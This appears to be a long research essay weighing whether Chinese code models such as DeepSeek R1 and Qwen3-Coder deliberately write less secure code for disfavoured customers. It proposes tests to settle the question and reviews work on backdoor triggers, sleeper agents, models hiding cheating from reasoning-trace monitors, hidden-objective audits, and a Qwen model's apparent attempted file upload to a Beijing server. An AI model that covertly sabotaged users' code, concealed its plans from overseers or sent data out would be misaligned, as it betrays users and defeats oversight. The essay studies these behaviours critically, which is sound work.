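The published coding studies don't measure how sharp the triggers are. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen lists a paraphrase of a banned group's name or a comparable group that Beijing doesn't object to. However, CrowdStrike's list does include "a cybersecurity company tracking Chinese hackers" and "a cybersecurity company tracking malicious hackers", which differ by one word. If CrowdStrike combined its phrases as its totals suggest, each of these appeared in 2,250 requests to R1, which would be enough to detect a gap of a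 little over three percentage points between their rates. CrowdStrike hasn't published either rate.

A more basic limit of all these tests is that researchers can find only the triggers they think to try. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger". Without the phrase, the model answers as accurately as before, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to discover the behaviour. A weak effect for "Tibet" is therefore almost no evidence about whether R1 also responds strongly to some obscure phrase.

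### Other tasks and languages

If someone ordered a model to serve a group badly in general, its translations and financial advice for that group should get worse along with its code. CrowdStrike's hypothesis also predicts this, because a model that behaves negatively whenever it sees the word "Uyghurs" should do so in other tasks as well as programming. Gaps that nobody ordered can also be broad, as Zhou and colleagues found for writing tasks.

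A fault that appeared in code but not in translation would count against a general order and against CrowdStrike's hypothesis. It would fit an order aimed at software, but also an accident of the training data. One explanation in Slashdot's extract from the Washington Post is that coding projects from places such as Tibet may be of lower quality, and a model could imitate them. That would have no obvious effect on its translations. Testing other tasks would therefore help much more in deciding whether the cause lies in the code the model learned from than in deciding whether anyone gave an order.

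All 50 of CrowdStrike's tasks and all eight of Booz Allen's involve code. The evidence on Qwen3-Coder may be even narrower. Booz Allen's chart uses a request for an internal admin console as its example, and Help Net Security describes the comparison as a test with that one program. If the 130% increase comes from a single task, we don't know whether the model also wrote worse payment scripts or login systems for the US agency. In Hirundo's web service, apps for an American contractor were easier to hack, which gives some reason to think the fault isn't confined to admin consoles.

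Booz Allen also asked its models to find planted flaws in existing code, but the scores are missing and would need careful interpretation. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how irrelevant framing affects such audits. With neutral wording, Meta's Llama 3.3 found 52% of the flaws in C and C++ programs. It found 11% with one version of a positive framing and 38% with another. The version that cut detection to 11% also cut false alarms from 49% to 7%, so it had made the model less likely to report any flaw, real or not. If a Chinese model found fewer flaws for an American customer, researchers would have to check whether flattering but non-political wording had the same effect.

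Outside code, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled test of refusals, rather than quality, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, for example replacing Beijing and Shanghai with Washington and Atlanta, or with the fictional Kingsport and Fairhaven.

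The Chinese models refused far more often when the setting was China, and they refused at similar rates in foreign and fictional settings. This rules out that any place name would have had the same effect, which CrowdStrike's published figures can't do for Tibet. But a model's refusal to help organise a petition in Beijing doesn't show that it would also translate badly for a Uyghur charity.

Differences between languages are hard to interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found some that no obvious directive would explain. DeepSeek, Qwen and the French model Mistral all refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some of the apparent refusals were cases where the model said it didn't know the person. Booz Allen ran its tests in English and Mandarin, but according to its appendix, the published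 findings come from the English prompts. Even if Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for American agencies only in English, that would not be clear evidence of an order aimed at foreigners.

The form of a refusal can also change with the language. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models more often deflected a request in Chinese instead of refusing it outright. Anyone who counted only explicit refusals would wrongly conclude that the models were more helpful in Chinese.

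### Comparing companies

If the Chinese state ordered every laboratory to weaken code for Americans, every laboratory's models should show the effect. The wide variation in Booz Allen's results seems like good evidence against a general order, but only if companies respond to the same order in similar ways.

We can check this with censorship, because we know the state requires it. The results vary a lot between models. Naseh and colleagues gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, and it clearly refused only 13, compared with about 270 for R1.

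Newer models are more alike, as Liu and colleagues' results show. The percentages come from 72 requests for each setting.

| Model | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

All four models refused more often when the setting was China, by about 38 to 79 points depending on the model. Some of the refusals came from the companies' content filters instead of the models. Liu and colleagues didn't try to establish whether regulation caused the pattern, but the pattern is roughly what we would expect if several companies were following the same content law in their own ways.

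A general order to degrade code might also affect companies' models by different amounts, but it should still shift them all in the same direction. Kimi's unchanged score is some evidence against a general order, but not against an order to Alibaba alone.

A shared fault wouldn't prove a shared order either. Chen and colleagues found that natural backdoors can pass between models that learned from the same dataset or through distillation. If two Chinese companies fine-tuned on the same public collection of code, their models could react badly to the same words even if no official was involved.

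Claims about Chinese models as a group also need evidence from more than a few models. Booz Allen tested five models, only one of them American, and the American model's flaw score showed the most favourable change. Even if the developer's nationality made no difference, the American model would have a one-in-five chance of ranking best.

Liu and colleagues had the same problem with eight models. The refusal rate of Chinese models minus that of American models was 18 points higher for political requests than for other harmful requests. But when the researchers reassigned the nationality labels in every possible way, 24% of the arrangements gave a difference at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini made the difference disappear. Comparing each model with itself gave a much clearer result.

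### Who gets the worst code

Which customers get the worst code may also help identify the cause. A government that wanted to weaken software for strategic reasons would probably target foreign agencies, armed forces and important companies. If the worse code is a side effect of censorship, it should mainly affect the names in the political training data, such as Falun Gong and Taiwan. If it comes from a general association with wrongdoing, it should affect whichever groups the training text condemns most.

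R1's results fit the last of these best. Its highest reported flaw rate was for the Islamic State, which governments and news reports worldwide condemn. According to Slashdot's extract, requests for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong were only "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code. One Slashdot commenter suggested that a model trained on many texts describing Falun Gong and the Islamic State as bad might infer that the user wants code for "BAD THINGS". This is close to CrowdStrike's hypothesis, but ordinary text could be enough to create the association, at least for the Islamic State.

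R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, which is hard to reconcile with an order from Beijing to undermine China's rivals. Tom's Hardware mentions that DeepSeek might be trying harder to win American business, or that the training data might contain more good examples from the United States. The second explanation would not require a directive. An order could still have named only separatists and banned groups, but that wouldn't explain why the Islamic State had the highest rate unless the list also included jihadists.

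Qwen3-Coder's apparent bias against American agencies and contractors is more suspicious, but a pattern that suits a government's foreign policy can arise without an order, as Claude's results for Iranians suggest. It would help to know how Qwen3-Coder treats other governments. Booz Allen used the Islamic State as a control but published no flaw rate for it. If the model's code was just as bad for the Islamic State as for the US agency, that would suggest a general reaction to disfavoured customers.

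Liu and colleagues' work suggests a better way to tell whether models are responding to enemies or to sensitive subjects. They found that Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people than requests that only expressed a view, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The refusals seem to follow what worries censors more than who opposes the Communist Party.

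The same comparison would work for code. A researcher could ask for a website for a rally supporting the Chinese government and another for a rally opposing it. Worse code for both would suggest a side effect of censorship, since an order to sabotage opponents should not degrade the code written for supporters.

### Whether the flaws would help an attacker

A saboteur wants the customer to install the program, so it should work apart from its hidden weakness. A careless programmer makes all kinds of mistakes, including some that don't help an attacker. The secret values in R1's payment script for the Tibetan bank would help a thief, but the script wasn't valid PHP, so a customer would probably fix it or throw it away.

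R1's website for the Uyghur community worked, but its administrator's panel could be opened without logging in. That would be very useful to anyone who wanted members' details, but the owner could discover the flaw the same way. The program also hashed passwords properly. It would be odd for a saboteur to leave that protection in place, although it might make the site look more trustworthy.

Booz Allen's appendix describes another ambiguous case. When MiniMax M2.5 wrote code for a missile-related task, the program tried to load six software packages that don't exist. This normally just makes a program fail. An attacker could publish a malicious package under one of those names, but would first have to know or guess the name.

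The Booz Allen (2026) press release claims that the flaws were obfuscated. To support this, the firm would need to compare the share of flaws that scanners missed in code for the US agency with the share they missed in code for the neutral customer. If the shares were the same, the flaws in the agency's code would be more numerous but no better hidden.

The mix of flaws could be more informative than any single example. Someone who trains a model to sabotage code has to choose what the bad examples look like, so we might expect a large increase in a few types of flaw. Tran's team, for instance, planted five specific ones. If code for an American agency repeatedly lacked the same login check but was otherwise as good as usual, that would be a strong sign of deliberate training.

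If the code also had more crashes, missing features and ordinary bugs, a general loss of effort or attention would be more likely. R1's invalid PHP is weak evidence of such a loss. CrowdStrike could provide much better evidence by publishing how often each type of flaw appeared with and without the political phrases.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test most of these signs on Qwen3-Coder and R1 by running the downloaded weights. They would ask each model to write the same programs for a few customers chosen in advance, and hide the customers' names from whoever grades the code. The following results would favour each explanation.

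| Comparison | Order to degrade | Side effect of censorship | No relevant directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong by name, the same movement described without its name, a similar movement that China allows, and an invented one | Much worse code for Falun Gong, normal code for the other movements | Somewhat worse code for Falun Gong under either wording, fading for the others | Similar code for all, or slightly worse for every unusual customer |
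| Organisers of a rally for the Chinese government and of a rally against it | Worse code only for the opponents | Worse code for both | No consistent difference from the same rallies abroad |
| Payroll software for American, Japanese, Brazilian and Chinese agencies | Worse code for China's rivals | Worse code for China's rivals, if political training taught a bias towards China | Similar code for all four |
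| Security flaws and ordinary bugs | More security flaws of a few types, in programs that otherwise work | More of both | More of both, if there is any difference |

The comparison between governments wouldn't show whether the cause was an order or a learned bias towards China. The types of flaw might distinguish them, since a general bias is unlikely to remove one particular login check and leave everything else intact.

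The test also needs a neutral customer and a harmless but odd one, to check whether an irrelevant detail distracts the model. A comedy film crew would be a good odd customer, because another Slashdot commenter suggested that mentioning "the Monty Python movie crew" might cause the same problem as mentioning Falun Gong.

That makes 12 customers. Detecting a gap as small as the lower estimate for Tibet takes about 1,500 programs per customer, so the team would need about 18,000 programs from each model. This is manageable, since CrowdStrike sent more requests than that to each model it tested. A much smaller sample would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Booz Allen reported for Qwen3-Coder.

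The team could test whether the problem extends beyond code by adding tasks with easily checked answers, such as translating a contract or calculating the tax on a payroll. It should also run every task on American models. With four models from each country, there are 70 ways to assign the nationality labels, so a perfect split in the predicted direction would happen by chance only 1 time in 70.

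Before starting, researchers who disagree about the cause should each write down how probable they think each result would be under each explanation. This would stop anyone from deciding afterwards that an order would have produced whatever they found. It would also show which comparisons they expect to be informative, so they could drop the others.

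## Evidence from reasoning traces, weights, documents and people

Other evidence bears more directly on the cause than flaw rates do. Researchers can read a model's reasoning traces and, if the model is open, examine or alter its weights. The only direct evidence of what anyone intended comes from the files and staff of the company that trained the model.

### What the models wrote before answering

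CrowdStrike's researchers ran R1 themselves, so they could read its reasoning traces when it refused to write code for Falun Gong. Some traces described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and included the concern that helping "might be against policies", then turned to the technical side and laid out a detailed plan, often with system requirements and pieces of code. R1 still answered with a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike calls this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch". No outside filter was running, so the refusal came from the weights.

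R1's refusal evidently didn't depend on its reasoning, which had reached the opposite conclusion. DeepSeek may have crudely implemented an order to censor by training the model to give a stock refusal for certain names without training the reasoning to match.

The traces that Booz Allen published from newer models are more consistent. When DeepSeek V4-Pro was asked to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, its reasoning mentioned China's ban on the group and concluded that the model should decline. Kimi K2.5's reasoning also mentioned the ban, but its answer to the user read like a polite ethical objection. When asked in Mandarin for an FBI tip line for Chinese whistleblowers, Qwen3-Coder reproduced the official description of Falun Gong as an illegal cult.

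Only one of the published traces comes with worse code. It is from MiniMax M2.5, which was given a generic system prompt and a task involving air defence and missile data. In the trace, the model quoted a rule against "assistance with military or warfare activities", including work on systems designed to kill people, but wrote the code anyway. The program tried to load the six non-existent packages, and Semgrep, an automatic checker, found more problems in it than in any of MiniMax's other provocative tests.

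Booz Allen cites such traces as evidence that some models invoke a content rule and then "quietly degrade the code". One run can't establish that. The missile task differed from the ordinary tasks, and a model may invent package names because it has little information about missile software. Asking for the same program many times, for both a military customer and a civilian one, would show whether the rule contributed to the bugs.

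Booz Allen also claims that MiniMax quoted its training rule "verbatim", but the appendix doesn't print an original to compare it with. The model could have made up the wording, as chatbots sometimes do when users ask for their system prompts.

All the rules in these traces concern whether to help. The MiniMax rule doesn't mention China or the United States, and none of the others requires weaker code, missing login checks or less effort. The traces are therefore good evidence that developers trained these models to refuse certain work, but contain no sign of an order to degrade it.

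CrowdStrike quotes R1's reasoning only from requests that R1 refused. It omits the most useful traces, those R1 wrote before producing insecure code, such as the payment script for the Tibetan bank. If R1 planned in that trace to keep secret values out of the code but included them anyway, the fault arose while it was writing the program. If the plan was already careless, the fault arose earlier. CrowdStrike could compare the traces behind flawed programs with those behind secure ones, and count how often Tibet or a policy is mentioned in each group.

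### How far to trust a trace

The lack of a sabotage rule in these traces is evidence against a directive only if such a rule would tend to appear in the traces of a model trained to follow it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) suggests that it often wouldn't. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in R1's trace in 39% of these cases and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 25%.

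A model can read a hint in its prompt, but a trained habit isn't written there. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to our problem because the researchers trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. At a rate of 2%, someone who read 100 independent traces would have a 13% chance of finding no mention of the hint.

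A developer can also train a model to leave its plans out of its reasoning trace. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its trace revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Hubinger and colleagues trained some of their backdoored models to reason in writing about their hidden goal, and others to act on the trigger without written reasoning.

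The Indian Express reports a newer example from Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. In October 2026, one of Alibaba's models wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, then tried to upload a file. A trace can therefore be wrong about what the model does next, as well as about why it does it.

A trace containing "write insecure code for Uyghur customers" would still be very important evidence. Researchers would need to check whether the same rule appeared in many runs, and only when the prompt named Uyghurs. Even then, the rule might be an invented explanation for behavior the model had learned by accident. The absence of such an instruction from the published traces is weak evidence against an order, because few traces have been published and a secret order would probably leave little sign in them.

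### Removing the political alignment from Qwen3-Coder

Researchers can test a cause directly by altering a model's weights. If political training makes a model's code worse for some customers, removing the effects of that training should remove the difference. Hirundo tried this on the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder.

Hirundo took its web service from BaxBench, a public benchmark. Each user of the service has an account for storing a private secret. According to Luria, Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded, and as leaking if any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets. BaxBench normally scores only apps that pass a full functional check, but Hirundo tested every app that ran because the compact model writes too many that fail the check.

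The published gap of 19% is relative. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that attackers could break into 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one.

| Comparison in the original model | Apps | Gap | Gap after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US contractor against Chinese contractor | 190 each | 70% against 59% | None |
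| Leaking: Hong Kong democracy group | 190 for the group | 28% more likely | None |
| Hackable, with an instruction to write secure code: US contractor against neutral customers | 70 against 140 | 27% more likely | None |

The treatment is a form of "unlearning", which alters weights to remove a behaviour. Hirundo says in a press release that its general method is to trace which data influenced the behaviour and then edit the weights directly. After the treatment, Hirundo had the altered model build the same apps with the same prompts and settings. Luria reports that all three gaps disappeared, and that on ten other coding tasks the altered model built working apps as often as the original.

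That last result matters because a damaged model might treat all customers equally by writing bad code for everyone. Some evidence also suggests that the treatment changes political behaviour. Hirundo says the treatment reduced the share of censored or party-aligned answers on sensitive topics from 89.8% to 2.8% in Qwen3.6, a related Alibaba model.

### What the closed gap supports

The original gap between the two contractors is 11 percentage points. With 190 apps each, the standard error is about 4.9 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2.5% of the time. That is reasonable evidence if Hirundo chose the comparison in advance, but weaker evidence if it picked the comparison from several. There were more than three gaps to choose from, because there were two kinds of flaw and at least four kinds of customer.

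The evidence that the treatment closed the gap is weaker still. Each model's gap has sampling error, so the change between them has a standard error of about 7 points. Even if the gap fell from 11 points to zero, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in nine. A gap chosen because it was large would also tend to shrink in any second sample, even one from the untreated model. The fact that all three gaps closed is more persuasive, although two of them involve the same American contractor.

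A larger repeat could settle this. It would need about 600 apps per customer from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point change at the usual 5% significance threshold. Both models' weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it.

If the result holds up, it will be strong evidence that the cause is in the weights, because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the weights between the two rounds. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* concludes that the flaws could depend on the model's "settings", but Hirundo kept the ordinary settings the same.

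The link to political training is less certain, because Hirundo compared only two versions of the model. Even training unrelated to politics might disturb a small difference between customers. To rule this out, Hirundo would need to retrain a third copy on non-political examples, changing the weights by a similar amount. It could also use the same unlearning method on a fourth copy to remove something unrelated, such as a habit of giving long answers. If the gap closed in these copies too, the political content of the treatment wouldn't be the reason it closed.

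Hirundo argues that fine-tuning only steers a model's behaviour and leaves the root cause in place. That may be true of strong backdoors, since most of the planted behaviour in Tran and colleagues' model survived retraining on 8,000 secure programs. But the gap in Qwen3-Coder is far smaller, so ordinary retraining might remove it. A related test would be easy to run on Perplexity's retrained version of R1, because its weights are public. Applying CrowdStrike's method to that model would show whether conventional retraining against censorship also removes R1's coding gap.

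If these controls supported Hirundo, the result would favour a side effect of political training over a separately planted backdoor, because there's no obvious reason why removing political answers would also remove an unrelated rule about American contractors. But it wouldn't rule out an order. A developer who trained a model to write worse code for Beijing's rivals might rely on the same learned distinction between friendly and hostile groups that shapes the model's political answers. Removing that distinction would also remove the sabotage.

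Luria says that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found "early evidence of backdoors", and compares Qwen3-Coder to a sleeper agent. Both terms suggest that somebody planted the behaviour, but Hirundo's experiment didn't test whether anyone did. Hirundo sells the treatment and links to the treated model in the same post, so it benefits if buyers think the fault is dangerous and can be fixed. CBS News asked Alibaba about Hirundo's earlier work on Qwen's censorship and got no response.

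### Searching for a hidden objective

Hirundo started with a suspected cause and tried to remove it. An auditor can also start with no particular suspicion and search a model for a goal its developer hid. Researchers test how well this works with blind exercises in which one team plants an objective and others try to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the automatic scoring systems used in training would reward, even when users wouldn't like it. For example, the model had learned that these systems favoured recipes containing chocolate, so it put chocolate in unsuitable dishes. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model.

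Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and the exercise can't show how much the weights helped without the data. This matters for R1 and Qwen3-Coder because outsiders have their weights but not their training data.

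Automated auditors do worse. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the root cause of a planted behaviour in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Combining the results of many separate investigations raised this to 42%. So if an audit of R1 with these tools found no hidden objective, that would be only weak evidence that it had none.

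Microsoft's developers say their scanner for backdoored models works best when a trigger always produces the same output. Backdoors that produce insecure code are particularly hard to detect because a model can write insecure code in thousands of ways.

Reading a model's internal activity may be more promising. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers applied a simple formula to the internal activity of the models from *Sleeper Agents*. It almost perfectly separated the moments when a model was about to misbehave from ordinary ones. They warned that a planted backdoor might be easier to detect this way than one that arose naturally.

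A similar test on Qwen3-Coder might show whether it internally distinguishes secure from insecure code when writing for an American agency. If flawed programs for the agency came with a strong internal signal of insecurity, and equally flawed programs for neutral customers didn't, the model would probably have learned to choose the flaws. If the signals were the same, the flaws would more likely be careless mistakes.

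Even a successful audit does not by itself show whether a model's developers intended the behaviour it finds. Betley's team showed that a model can acquire malicious behaviour nobody asked for. In the blind exercises, the organisers knew that the objective was deliberate because they had planted it. An auditor who found that Qwen3-Coder had a preference for harming American agencies would still have to find out how the model acquired it.

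### The Qwen model that tried to reach a Beijing server

On 23 October 2026, Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to The Standard's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, the model instead inventoried its host computer and then tried to upload a test file to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection, but Cohere said it could have succeeded on an ordinary developer's laptop.

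The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that Cohere offered two explanations for the model's attempt to send a file abroad, a deliberate mechanism for calling home and harmless remnants of its training. Cohere said that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can tell which is right. The attempted upload isn't targeted degradation, but the dispute over its cause is very similar.

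Outside researchers favoured the second explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default. The file contained only placeholder text, which fits this explanation because a spying mechanism would be more useful if it sent the information the model had just collected about the machine. But an attacker might send a harmless test file first to check the connection.

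To find out what had triggered the attempt, Cohere then gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. Some of the completed commands contained addresses of Alibaba's servers in China. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour and didn't measure how often it happens unprompted. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such prompting, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*.

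The critics are right that the completions provide little evidence about whether the model was trained to send data home. A model trained to do that would know the addresses, but so would one trained in Alibaba's simulations, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Cohere's answer is also fair, because the completions don't explain away the first attempt.

Such attempts are too rare for most people to check. The Standard reports a rate below one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, someone repeating the test would need roughly 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and more if the true rate is lower. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts in that time.

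When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces and a script to reproduce the behaviour. The Indian Express reports that a researcher who analysed them concluded that the model can invent suspicious addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere still says it can't tell whether Alibaba did. Cohere competes with Qwen and sells its own models to governments, so it could gain from suspicion of Chinese models. However, publishing the traces gave critics a way to challenge its account.

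Training remnants seem the more likely cause, but Alibaba holds the best evidence. Showing that the same storage address appeared in its training simulations would resolve most of the uncertainty. Records of who created the storage space and what it had received would also help. Alibaba hadn't commented when the first reports appeared.

### What records and witnesses could add

Records could distinguish between explanations that testing can't tell apart. A written instruction would show whether an official or manager had asked for worse output or only for approved political content. Its date would also matter, because an instruction written after a model's release couldn't have shaped its weights.

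Training data would be almost as useful. An investigator could search it for coding requests that name Tibet or an American agency, and check whether the answers contain more flaws than similar answers for other customers. A planted rule would be much less likely if the search found no such pattern. Extra flaws wouldn't prove intent, since the flawed programs might have come from real websites, so the investigator would also need to know who wrote or selected the examples and what those people were told to produce.

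Internal messages are the best evidence that a company knew about a side effect and left it in place, because the model's weights would be the same whether or not anyone had noticed.

A witness could reveal an order that no one wrote down, such as a request from an intelligence officer to a single engineer. Witnesses can be mistaken or have grudges, so their accounts need independent support, ideally from a detail that outsiders can check in the model. For example, a former employee who named a previously unknown trigger phrase would be very convincing if the phrase triggered the degradation in a downloaded copy of the model.

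### How investigators proved intent at Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a settled case in which investigators had all these kinds of evidence. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported emissions tests of diesel cars on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, although it met the limit in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. Much like CrowdStrike's readers, regulators at this stage knew that results differed between two conditions but couldn't rule out an innocent explanation.

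After further testing, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software recognised official emissions tests. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later extracted the software from the cars' engine computers and explained how it worked in *How They Did It*. The software compared the distance driven over time with the known pattern of the tests, and when a drive didn't match, it switched to settings that allowed more pollution. It's hard to see an innocent reason for such code, but it doesn't show who approved it.

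Evidence that Volkswagen acted deliberately came from its records and employees. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and accepted a statement of facts describing a November 2006 meeting, where engineers who had objected to the emissions software explained its purpose to a supervisor. The supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. The statement also describes employees deleting documents when they expected an order to preserve them. At least one engineer had already pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors.

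A case against an AI developer would depend even more on records than the case against Volkswagen did. Volkswagen's software contained readable code that checked for the official driving pattern, but a language model's weights contain no such code to check for a topic like Tibet. The closest equivalent is the training data, which DeepSeek and Alibaba keep private.

American prosecutors also had power over Volkswagen, which had staff and a large market in the United States, but they have less over DeepSeek. Luria mentions that House committees are investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Cursor for using Chinese models, but these companies have no special access to Alibaba's or Moonshot's training records. China's regulator can demand an explanation of the training data, but it has little reason to publish one that would embarrass the state.

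### The records that exist

There appears to be no public instruction, training file, internal message or witness showing that anyone ordered a language model to write worse code for a political or national group. The closest record of any deliberate degradation is a passage about Fable 5's hidden restriction in a system card from Anthropic, an American company. The passage proves Anthropic's intent but doesn't document anything that happened at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

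Documents about Chinese censorship have leaked. China Digital Times has published instructions from censors to the media for many years. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on an exposed database of 133,000 examples that someone in China had prepared so that a language model could identify politically sensitive material. Such records support the claim that Chinese institutions order censorship and use language models for it, but they don't mention weakening anyone's software.

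That silence counts slightly against an order, since a widespread policy would involve many people and might eventually leak. A small operation run by an intelligence agency would be much less likely to leak. R1 has been public for less than two years, while Volkswagen's secret lasted almost nine years after the 2006 meeting, even though engineers and supervisors knew about it and the cars were on public roads.

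A developer that wanted to clear its name could let an independent auditor search its fine-tuning data for mentions of the affected customers, read the instructions given to the people who prepared the data, and interview those people in private. The auditor might miss an order that only one engineer knew about, but could check whether the developer had trained its model on deliberately flawed code.
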